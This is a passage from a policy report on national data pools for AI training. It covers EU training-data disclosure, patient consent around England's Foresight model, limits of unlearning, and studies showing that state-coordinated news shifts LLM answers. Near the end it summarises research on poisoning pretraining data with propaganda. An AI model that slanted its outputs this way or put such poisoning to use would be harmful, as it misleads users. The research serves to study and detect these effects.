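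The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training, and developers must:

- choose one of three size ranges for each type of data;
- name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type;
- list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content;
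- state whether they used customers' data, and from which services;
- name the models that produced any synthetic data.

Developers don't have to disclose individual works or how much data came from each source. The size ranges are very wide, and the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticises this choice because it had proposed precise figures for size and composition.

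The form requires developers to disclose the least about the kinds of data that a national pool would supply. If rights holders have licensed a dataset commercially, the developer only has to tick a box and give the type of data. If the dataset came through a data intermediary or from another private source, the developer must name it only if it is already publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. The Commission's reasons are that developers have trade secrets and that rights holders already know what they licensed. The second reason makes sense for a publisher that signed a contract, but not for a patient whose hospital signed one, because the patient may not know what was licensed.

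A dataset from an open catalogue such as India's AIKosh would count as public, and the developer would have to name it if it was large enough. A dataset bought on a Chinese exchange might appear only as a ticked box or a vague sentence. European patient records could be easier to trace, because the health data access bodies will publish who received which datasets, making those datasets publicly known. But many medical models are too specialised to count as general-purpose, so their developers would not have to publish a summary. Developers of models that are not available in the EU would not have to publish one either.

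Poland's digital affairs ministry filled in the form for PLLuM, the family of Polish language models it developed, in *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026). The ministry identifies the exact web snapshot and Wikipedia copies it used, so an outsider could download the same raw files. It also says it increased the share of official documents, which it collected from government websites. But for licensed text, it only ticks a box. Its synthetic data came from two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x22B, for which it could find no summary. It built PLLuM by further training existing models from Google, Meta and Mistral. All three came out before August 2025, so their developers do not have to publish summaries until next August.

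Compliance has improved, at least in the number of summaries published. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of those six companies, and another 46 models that appeared to need one. In August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

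The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Where the form calls for a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources". It describes its private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

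A good grade mainly shows that a developer has filled in the form well. Bria AI's image model scored almost 95 percent for usefulness in the January assessment, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that the company used only licensed data, about which the form requires little detail. A developer that trained entirely on a closed national pool could probably also get an A. The Commission checks whether developers have completed the form correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

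California's law is no stricter. Since January 2026 it has required a "high-level summary" of training data, which need not include a searchable list of works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI is still challenging the law as a threat to its trade secrets and free speech. A second California bill would require a list of the registered copyrighted works used in training. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June that this was practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. He is probably right about data from the open web. The operator of a pool could produce a list much more easily, at least of datasets, because it already knows its suppliers and their terms.

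More detailed disclosure would not necessarily be useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

### Better for insiders, worse for outsiders?

A national pool could produce better records than the open web and still be harder for outsiders to check. The table compares a typical controlled-access pool with the two main alternatives.

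| | Open web corpus | Developer's private corpus | Pool with controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Web address and date | Varies, and mostly unpublished | Supplier, terms and version, if the pool enforces its rules |
| Who can read the documents | Anyone | The developer | Approved users |
| Who can investigate a new question | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer | Approved users whose project passes review |
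| Who can confirm that a model used the data | The developer, or anyone if it publishes its training files | The developer | The developer, and the operator if training takes place inside the pool |

A closed pool could prevent outsiders from doing the kind of research that has been done on state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects for publication. Researchers were able to measure how much of this news was in web corpora because the corpora were open. Nobody had labelled the articles as state-coordinated, so the researchers developed their own way to recognise them, and others can download the same text and check the result. In a closed pool, they might find only a catalogue entry for "regional news, 2015 to 2025", with a good quality score. The entry could be complete and accurate by the pool's standards and still be useless to them, because a catalogue contains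 only the information its designers thought to include.

Models trained on the open web are hard to trace too, though. Leading developers filter web text in ways they don't publish and combine it with private data, so a study of Common Crawl gives only a rough idea of what GPT-6 Astra learned from. If a pool replaced some of a developer's private data and a few outside auditors could inspect it, the public would know more than it does now. Most of the data that governments want to pool was never open anyway. Outsiders would lose the most insight into training data if developers replaced public collections of news, books and official text with closed ones.

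Governments can avoid much of that loss, because a public body can usually publish text that contains no personal or secret information. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, had the best summary in the January assessment. The Polish ministry also used named public files, which shows that a government can improve a model's record without closing it.

Accredited auditors could use secure data environments to examine text that has to stay private. They could draw a random sample, search the full text and take out only the totals. This would let them study the actual records, which no outsider can do with a developer's private corpus. If developers also had to train inside the environment, auditors could compare the records with the training run.

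This would work well for questions that the auditor and the operator both expect. A researcher with an awkward new question would have to apply for permission and might wait months for a decision, as applicants for Finnish health data often do. The operator would see her searches before she published anything. Export rules could also limit what she reports, since many secure environments block small counts to protect people's identities. If she found three examples in a sample of 299 documents, the rules might stop her from publishing the number, let alone quoting the documents. A sample of 1,000 would give her about ten examples and a better chance of being allowed to publish the number, but readers would still have to trust her judgement of what counted as an example.

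Some of this can be fixed. The operator could publish a single hash for the whole pool before a public lottery chooses the documents for the sample, so that nobody could remove embarrassing items after learning which ones the auditor would see. Two teams could classify the same sample separately. The operator could accept queries from journalists and academics and let the auditors run them. It could also offer an enquiry service like the one the Commission recommends, in which developers voluntarily tell rights holders whether they crawled a particular website.

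These measures would make it harder to mislead an auditor, but she would still depend on the government that accredits her. She would also see only the training data that came from the pool. To learn what else went into the model, she would need similar access to the developer's own files, which the European summary does not provide.

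## What becomes of consent when data are pooled for training?

Few data pools get each person's consent before using their data to train a model. Most rely on a law or on permission from the organisation that holds the data, and some also let people opt out. This arrangement led to problems in England in 2025, when family doctors learned that researchers had trained a generative AI model on records that the National Health Service had collected for Covid-19 research. The project has been on hold since.

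### Four meanings of "consent"

People use "consent" for four different arrangements. A patient who takes a blood-pressure drug would have a different amount of control under each.

Under individual agreement, a person's record stays out of the pool unless she says yes. The job seekers on the Guiyang exchange and the singers in the Choral Data Trust agreed this way.

With an opt-out, a patient's record enters the pool unless she objects. The European Health Data Space will have an opt-out, and England already has two, both with exceptions. A "Type 1 objection", which a patient registers with her general practitioner, stops the practice from sharing her identifiable information for anything except her own care. The "national data opt-out" is meant to keep confidential patient information out of research and planning across the health service.

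With institutional permission, an organisation decides on a person's behalf whether to share her data. Each English GP practice is the legal controller of its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so its partners decide what to share and are legally responsible for that decision. Catalogues, exchanges and data spaces mostly depend on this kind of permission.

The law can allow health records to be pooled without the patient's permission, and sometimes without her doctor's. Findata can release coded Finnish records without asking patients. In England, the health secretary can direct NHS England, which runs the health service, to collect data from GP practices, and the practices must supply it.

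Health pools usually rely on legal authority plus an opt-out, an institutional check or both. Industrial pools depend on permission from institutions. Individual agreement is rare in both, because asking millions of people is expensive and many never reply. An opt-out avoids that expense by treating everyone who doesn't object as having agreed, including people who have never heard of the pool.

A signed consent form can be a poor guide to what someone would accept. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers are training general-purpose models on brain recordings that hospitals and laboratories collected for much narrower purposes, in some cases decades ago. A person who agreed to a brain scan for an epilepsy study could not have known that the recording might later help to build a model for a sleep headband. Hanley and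 colleagues suggest focusing less on who owns such data and more on stewardship and collective governance.

### How Foresight came to use Covid-19 records

In the spring of 2020, GP practices faced intense demand for data about the pandemic. NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, offered to collect their records centrally and handle the requests itself. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) supported the plan through a joint committee.

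According to NHS England's notice to patients (2026), practices have a legal duty to supply the data, which NHS England collects every month and may use for Covid-19 purposes. NHS England agreed to respect Type 1 objections even though the law did not require it to. The national data opt-out does not apply to the collection, so only patients who have registered a Type 1 objection can stay out. As an institutional check, NHS England also undertook to consult the BMA and the RCGP on every request for access.

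Researchers at University College London and King's College London built a model called Foresight to predict what will happen to patients. It works much like a language model, but it predicts the next medical event in a patient's history instead of the next word. One history might run from a diagnosis of high blood pressure to a prescription and then a hospital admission.

An earlier version of Foresight used records from two NHS trusts. For the national version, the researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment on the records of about 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types from November 2018 to December 2023, which works out to about 175 events per person.

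The universities announced the project in May 2025, and by early June the doctors' joint committee had objected. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee's members had not known that anyone was using the GP data to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

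RCGP (2025) said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". But patients had not individually given permission for the Covid-19 collection either. The doctors were really defending a limit on how the data could be used and their own right to be consulted.

### Who had approved the project?

The researchers got access through the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). In 2020 the centre had received approval for a broad programme on Covid-19 and heart disease. Its own board approved new projects within that programme, including Foresight.

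medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained to the ICO in July 2025. In medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the group argues that the project should also have gone to NHS England's independent advisory group on data and to a panel of GPs. It found no sign in the published minutes that either had reviewed Foresight. It also reports that NHS England ended the centre's power to approve projects in June 2025, and that when the advisory group examined the centre's other pending projects, it did not support most of them.

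The complaint also disputes that the records were anonymous. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of those births remain in the data after her name is removed, and together they are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knew the dates and could search the data could find the rest of her medical history. The group adds that the project had no way to show that the trained model did not contain personal data.

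NHS England and the researchers have a serious defence. Neither the records nor the model left the secure environment, and only approved researchers could use them. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the data or the model. medConfidential itself accepted in its complaint that the model was in a locked folder under NHS England's control. There is also a medical reason to use everyone's records. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) explains that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases, and that a model can only serve patients like those in its training data. Members of the public also helped to review and approve the project.

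It is harder to say whether it was Covid-19 research. The researchers acknowledged from the start that they could use the data only for that purpose, and hoped to extend the model to other uses later. But the examples in the announcement were hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses in general. Almost any illness since 2020 has some connection with the pandemic, so a rule that allows "Covid-19 purposes" limits very little unless someone outside the project decides what qualifies. The GP panel could have made that decision before training began.

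Most of what is known about the ICO's conclusions comes from its critics. In September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its disclosure log, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). A year later, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reported that the ICO had found NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data. By this account, the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that the project was for Covid-19. medConfidential thinks the ICO believed HDR UK too readily.

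The project was still paused in the autumn of 2026. In August the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. They had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had begun to measure its accuracy when they lost access. They had not yet asked to take any results out, so nobody outside can tell how well Foresight works. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out that the praise for the model in 2025 is hard to reconcile with this lack of results. If the model does predict heart attacks well, the pause has also left patients without it for more than a year.

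### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 the government opened the pandemic records to other health research, but only for people who have agreed. According to *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026), a study must show that each participant explicitly consented to sharing data with that study, or that the law on people who lack mental capacity allows the sharing. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, which all recruit volunteers, were the first to apply. NHS England audited how they ask for consent, and a group that included the BMA and the RCGP was satisfied with the result.

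Foresight could not use this route, because nobody has asked 57 million people for explicit consent. The new rule also gives patients more control but GPs less. Practices must provide the data for the new purpose, though they don't need to take any action because NHS England already holds the data. Doctors' representatives had warned that reusing the records without asking patients could damage trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The health department replied that it would share data only with explicit consent.

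Ministers want to move more of these decisions away from practices. In a written answer of March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026), a health minister said the government would work towards national and regional decisions on access to all NHS data for research and planning, and would change the law where necessary. In its May bulletin, medConfidential (2026) objected that a health bill now before Parliament would let the health secretary take a copy of a patient's notes whenever this seemed "expedient", and that patients would have no choice about their records going into the national data platform. medConfidential opposes the bill, but Ali, a trainee GP, also describes the proposals as shifting control from clinicians to politicians.

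### When patients and doctors refuse

England had tried to pool GP records twice before Foresight. The first attempt, care.data, began in 2013. NHS England sent households a leaflet that did not name the scheme, and many people did not remember receiving it. Officials postponed the collection in 2014 and abandoned the scheme in 2016.

The second attempt, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, came in 2021. Patients had six weeks to opt out before NHS Digital was due to copy their records into a single database. The RCGP warned that many GPs were too busy to tell patients about it. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that opt-outs rose from about 107,000 in May to nearly 1.3 million in June. In July NHS Digital cancelled its planned September start and set no new date. It also promised to let patients opt out at any stage and to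 delete any of their data it had already collected.

In an August 2026 letter, a health minister gave a still higher estimate of the effect, writing that the 2021 scheme raised the national opt-out rate from below 1 percent of the population to above 5 percent (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). This is hard to reconcile with the monthly figures, since 1.4 million people would be only about 2.5 percent of England's population. Either many more opted out later, the rate was already higher than the minister thought, or the two sources count different kinds of opt-out.

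The minister was writing about a newer problem, mistrust of Palantir, the American company whose software NHS England's data platform uses. The minister worried that this mistrust would make patients less willing to share data. About 60,000 more people had opted out in four months, which is only about 0.1 percent of the population, but the platform's announcement in 2023 had prompted only about 20,000 opt-outs. People evidently care who handles their data, as the choir singers did when they were asked about other developers.

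Doctors can also refuse to share data. In May 2026 the BMA asked English GPs to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share patient data for purposes other than care. Tonkin (2026), in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, describes this as part of a month of collective action over a new contract, which the government had imposed after almost 17,000 GPs voted against it. The BMA wanted to show how much the health service depends on data from practices, and it also raised confidentiality, but the dispute was largely about workload. Patients had no say in this, whether or not they wanted researchers to have their records.

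Some patients want their doctors to refuse data sharing on their behalf. The campaign group Just Treatment publicised one such appeal in *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (August 2026).

### Why it is hard to withdraw after training

Suppose the woman with three children opts out a month after a developer has trained a model on her record. The operator can delete the record from the pool, as NHS Digital promised to do in 2021, but this does not change the finished model.

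The only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without her record. For a large model this costs as much as the first training run, far too much to spend on one person. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. It then has to retrain only the model that used her record. But models trained on small parts of the data tend to be less accurate, and the saving disappears when many people withdraw. If 60,000 people opted out and their records were spread evenly, each part would contain about 3,000 of those records, and the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

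"Unlearning" methods change the finished model instead. In one common approach, the developer runs training in reverse on the unwanted record, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it, while training normally on other records to preserve the model's abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but it often hides information without removing it. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned text from language models by training them briefly on related material, or by storing the weights with less precision.

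It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. The best test is to compare the model with one that never had the record, which requires the retraining that the developer wanted to avoid. Most experiments test unlearning on a book, a set of invented people or a whole subject. A single patient's 175 events usually leave a much fainter trace, which is harder to find and remove cleanly. Patients with unusual histories are the most likely to leave a trace that someone could recover, and their records are also the ones that a model of rare diseases needs most.

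For an ordinary patient, the privacy risk from leaving her data in the model may be very small. She may still object to helping a company or project she dislikes, and unlearning does little for her if the company keeps a model that her record helped to build.

Because Foresight never left the secure environment, NHS England could delete the whole model or require a new version trained without the data of people who have since opted out. Once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, nobody can recall every copy. The operator of a pool could therefore keep models inside a secure environment, give each one an expiry date and apply all the latest opt-outs whenever the developer trains a replacement. The woman's opt-out would then take effect in the next version, and she would know when to expect it.

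### Who goes missing?

People who opt out may differ from those who stay, in which case a model learns from an unrepresentative population. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population. If 15 percent of its members opt out and only 2 percent of everyone else does, the group makes up about 8.8 percent of the people who remain in the data.

Out of every 1,000 people, 100 belong to the group and 85 of them stay in the pool. Of the other 900, 882 stay. The pool therefore has 967 people, and the group's share is about 8.8 percent instead of 10. The overall opt-out rate is only 3.3 percent, so someone who looked only at that rate might not notice that the group's share had fallen.

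In a country of 57 million, the pool would still contain more than 4.8 million people from this group, which is plenty for learning about common illnesses. The developer could also correct the group's share by giving its records more weight. Weighting works only if the developer knows who belongs to the group and the members who left resemble those who stayed.

Giving a group more weight to make up for opt-outs may not correct the data if the people who opt out differ from those who stay. If a fifth of a group has an illness that people prefer to keep private, and 35 percent of those patients opt out, compared with 10 percent of everyone else, the group's overall opt-out rate is 15 percent. But the share of its remaining members with the illness falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent. Giving the whole group more weight doesn't change that share, so the model will underestimate the illness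 among the people who were most worried about disclosing it.

Asking for individual agreement could distort the data much more. If 5 percent of the group and 10 percent of everyone else signed up, the group would make up only 5.3 percent of the pool. This supports the Foresight researchers' argument for using whole-population data. Refusals by doctors have a different effect, because they remove a practice's whole neighbourhood, including people who would gladly have taken part.

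A developer may not need everyone's data, though. In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues trained a model of the same general kind on more than 7.6 billion events from the GP records of 23 million British patients. That is about three-quarters as many events as Foresight used, from well under half as many people. Whole-population data are valuable mainly for rare diseases and small groups, and less for the amount of training material.

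### Authors and the Creative Content Exchange

Authors, photographers and musicians have a stronger legal position than patients, because they usually own the copyright in their work and can sell a licence. But a single author has little hope of negotiating with an AI company. The UK government is testing whether a marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange, could help.

The Creative Content Exchange pilot was due to begin at the end of January 2026 and last 12 months, with the Natural History Museum taking part. The pilot starts with collections held by public institutions, according to Pinsent Masons' *How the Creative Content Exchange plays into UK AI policy* (2026). The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, described the material at bodies such as the National Archives, the British Library and the BBC as a "gold-mine" for AI companies. Officials want to find out whether developers will pay for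 it, whether the two sides can agree on a fair price, and whether the collections are worth more together. If the pilot succeeds, smaller companies and individual creators may later be able to sell through the exchange, which the government does not intend to run.

For now, the permission comes from institutions. A museum that photographed its own beetles can license the pictures without affecting anyone else. But an archive may own its recorded interviews while the people who told their life stories have no right to stop it from licensing the recordings. An institution that doesn't own the copyright in a work it holds would also need the copyright owner's permission to license it for training.

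The exchange would not settle what happens to work that isn't listed on it. The government at first favoured letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, but Nandy told a parliamentary committee in January that it had no workable way to do this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that creators will want an assurance that staying off the exchange does not make their work free to copy. It also doubts that small creators will get a fair price if they still have to bargain with much larger companies. Almost 15 years ago the government backed a "Copyright Hub" with similar aims, but it never became a general marketplace. Creators might do better if a collective body negotiated prices for them, but they would then have to accept its decisions about whom to deal with.

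### Should someone else decide for you?

Supporters of collective permission argue that it protects people better than a consent form that hardly anyone reads. To judge Foresight, a patient would have needed to understand secure environments, the terms of the pandemic collection and the chance that a model might memorise her history. A committee of doctors can study these things and demand changes. Collective decisions also protect people who would not have objected because they did not know about the project. In June 2025 the joint committee's request stopped work on the records of 57 million people, while a patient acting alone, however well informed, could at most have removed her own.

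But the committee acted after the training, and only because the announcement alerted it. Institutions also have their own interests. A research centre that approves projects wants them to succeed, and a doctors' union may withhold data to win a better contract. Neither has the undivided loyalty that trustees would owe to patients. If collective permission replaces the right to refuse, a patient who disagrees with her representatives cannot withhold her data.

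These objections are good reasons to keep an opt-out alongside collective permission. A committee is better placed than a patient to decide which purposes are acceptable and what a developer may do with the model, but the patient knows things the committee cannot, such as whether her former husband works in the hospital's data department. Overriding her refusal may be justified in an epidemic, when officials need to count every case. It is much harder to justify for a predictive model that could learn nearly as much from willing participants.

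An opt-out of this kind would do some harm to research, especially research on small groups. If patients opted out at the rate seen after the 2021 scheme, a pool would lose about one record in 20. A much higher rate would suggest that the people making the collective decisions had lost the public's trust, and forcing patients to stay in would hide that problem.

Patients can use an opt-out properly only if they hear about a project in time. medConfidential wants the NHS App, which patients already use for appointments and prescriptions, to show every project that uses their data. If the app also showed planned training runs, a patient could object before her record affected the model.

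## How does the make-up of a pool change what a model says?

A pool can change a model's answers on a subject if it supplies much of the text about that subject, or if the developer trains on it several times. The best evidence comes from news that the Chinese government scripts or selects. This news is common in open web data, and extra training on it made a small model more favourable to China's government. Nobody has published the same experiment on a national pool.

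### State-coordinated news in web data

In May 2026, Nature published *State media control influences large language models*, in which Waight, Yang and colleagues traced the influence of state-coordinated news in six studies. They began with two collections of Chinese articles. One had about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

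They then searched for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a publicly downloadable training corpus made from Common Crawl. They counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other 95 percent.

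About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent, depending on the name or term. The matched documents outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Other sites copy Wikipedia's text too, and when the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

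Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, and most contained passages of state-coordinated text rather than whole articles. A developer who blocked every state news site would therefore miss most of this text. The operator of a pool would have the same problem, because a supplier's name says little about whether its documents repeat such text.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the developers' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated news and gave the models the first half of each. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from other Chinese web text. The companies' training data therefore probably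 included some of this news, but the test cannot measure how much.

### Training a small model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They used a version with 13 billion weights and trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
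- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in topic, year and length;
- ordinary web text without state-coordinated news.

Every copy then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original Llama 2, which had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government in almost 80 percent of comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 percent. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful, because those articles covered similar events and also came from newspapers under state control. It suggests that the scripts had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese text or more text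 about Chinese politics.

When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web text still called it an autocratic state. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

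The 80 percent figure measures how often the model's answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model that became very slightly more favourable on every question would score 100. The experiment also probably exaggerates the effect of state news in a commercial model. The scripted articles were the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and later examples tend to have more influence. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could balance them. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and do not claim to know how closely it resembles commercial training.

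### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from this news mainly in Chinese, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China. They saw both answers in the same language, so they could not tell which was the translation. On average, 75.3 percent chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

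The researchers then used AI judges to test more models on 828 questions about six countries. Larger models showed a bigger gap between the languages. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 88.2 percent of comparisons for Claude Opus and 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The gap in answers about China persisted on 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked online.

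This gap could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their country without any script, and censors delete criticism that would otherwise have entered the training data. To see whether the pattern was more general, the team examined 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably the models described its government in the local language compared with English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local ones were slightly more critical. Patriotism alone is unlikely to explain this, since Swedes and Norwegians can be patriotic too. But countries with a controlled press also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the news caused the difference.

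The companies have since retired the models in these tests, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* found the same link with press freedom across the 37 countries. The newer tests leave out questions that a model refused to answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 24 percent of the questions in the Chinese–English test.

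According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer models also complete more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory. The size of the increase is uncertain because the newer models were given longer to answer and told to continue the text without comment.

*Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language, and it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Even its English answers described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". The model's leaning seemed milder when its own answers were compared across the two languages, because the Chinese answers about China were more favourable in only 59 percent of comparisons. Anyone testing a model built on a national pool would need both kinds of comparison, because comparing a model's answers across languages cannot detect a leaning that is equally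 strong in all of them.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone. They could identify only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, and they could not build a version of a commercial model without that text. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment that shows cause and effect used a small open model, and the evidence on commercial models is indirect.

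### What happens when publishers refuse

Government influence over training data can also grow because other sources leave. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied state media, defined broadly to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as Russia's RT. Their open dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for pretraining. They used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control, to separate independent outlets from government-controlled ones.

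In English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came in two steps. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while those from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, and those from controlled outlets changed much less.

Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that the second step results from publishers blocking web crawlers. This fits a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, that most major news organisations block AI companies' crawlers because the leading companies do not pay for access (FDD, 2026). State media are usually free to read and have no subscription income to protect.

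The share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose to 93 percent mainly because independent state media almost vanished from the crawl. State media of every kind fell from 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying these totals by the controlled share shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of English pages, though they had been at nearly 0.4 percent in early 2017. Independent state media fell from about 0.22 percent to little more than 0.01 percent. The study does not cover private newspapers, so it cannot show how the balance of news as a whole has changed.

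The result also depends on how the database classifies American outlets. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the share from controlled outlets still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

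A pool could change in the same way. Suppose it starts with 1,000 news articles, 600 from controlled outlets and 400 from independent ones. If the independent outlets withdraw nine-tenths of their articles, 640 remain, and the controlled outlets' share rises from 60 to 94 percent without any government publishing anything new.

Some suppliers find it much easier than others to refuse to contribute to a national pool. A ministry or state news agency will usually hand over its text when the government asks. A private newspaper may hold out for payment, and one that criticises the government may not want to hand over its archive at all. Respecting these refusals is better for consent but can narrow the range of views in the pool. The operator could pay publishers to take part and publish a list of those that declined, so that developers know what is missing.

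### How 1 percent of the data becomes 5 percent of the training

Developers set mixture weights, which determine how much of a model's training comes from each source, so a source's share of the training can differ from its share of the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, and 10 billion of them, or 1 percent, come from a national pool. If the developer uses the pool five times and everything else once, the model trains on 50 billion tokens from the pool and 990 billion from other sources. The pool then makes up about 4.8 percent of the training.

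More generally, if a pool makes up a fraction *s* of the corpus and the developer uses it *k* times, its share of the training is

*ks* / (1 − *s* + *ks*).

With ten repetitions, the same pool would make up about 9.2 percent of the training.

Some repetition happens without anyone choosing it. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models performed better when trained that way. A page saved in several crawls can therefore appear several times. The English part of Li and colleagues' dataset has 79 million articles but 21 million unique web addresses, so each address appears almost four times on average. This repetition gives state media extra weight only if other pages repeat less often, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

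Developers also choose when in training to use each source. For OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, the first 90 percent of the pretraining computation used a broad mix of web text and the last 10 percent used a smaller, more carefully filtered set (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*). A well-documented national pool would be an obvious candidate for the later set. If it made up a fifth of that set, it would account for only about 2 percent of the pretraining, but examples may have more influence at that stage.

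Even a very small share of slanted text in the training data can measurably shift a model's preferences. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that when such text made up 0.1 percent of pretraining data, small models' preferences shifted by about 19 percentage points, although ordinary post-training removed most of the effect in the larger ones.

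### Small languages and narrow subjects

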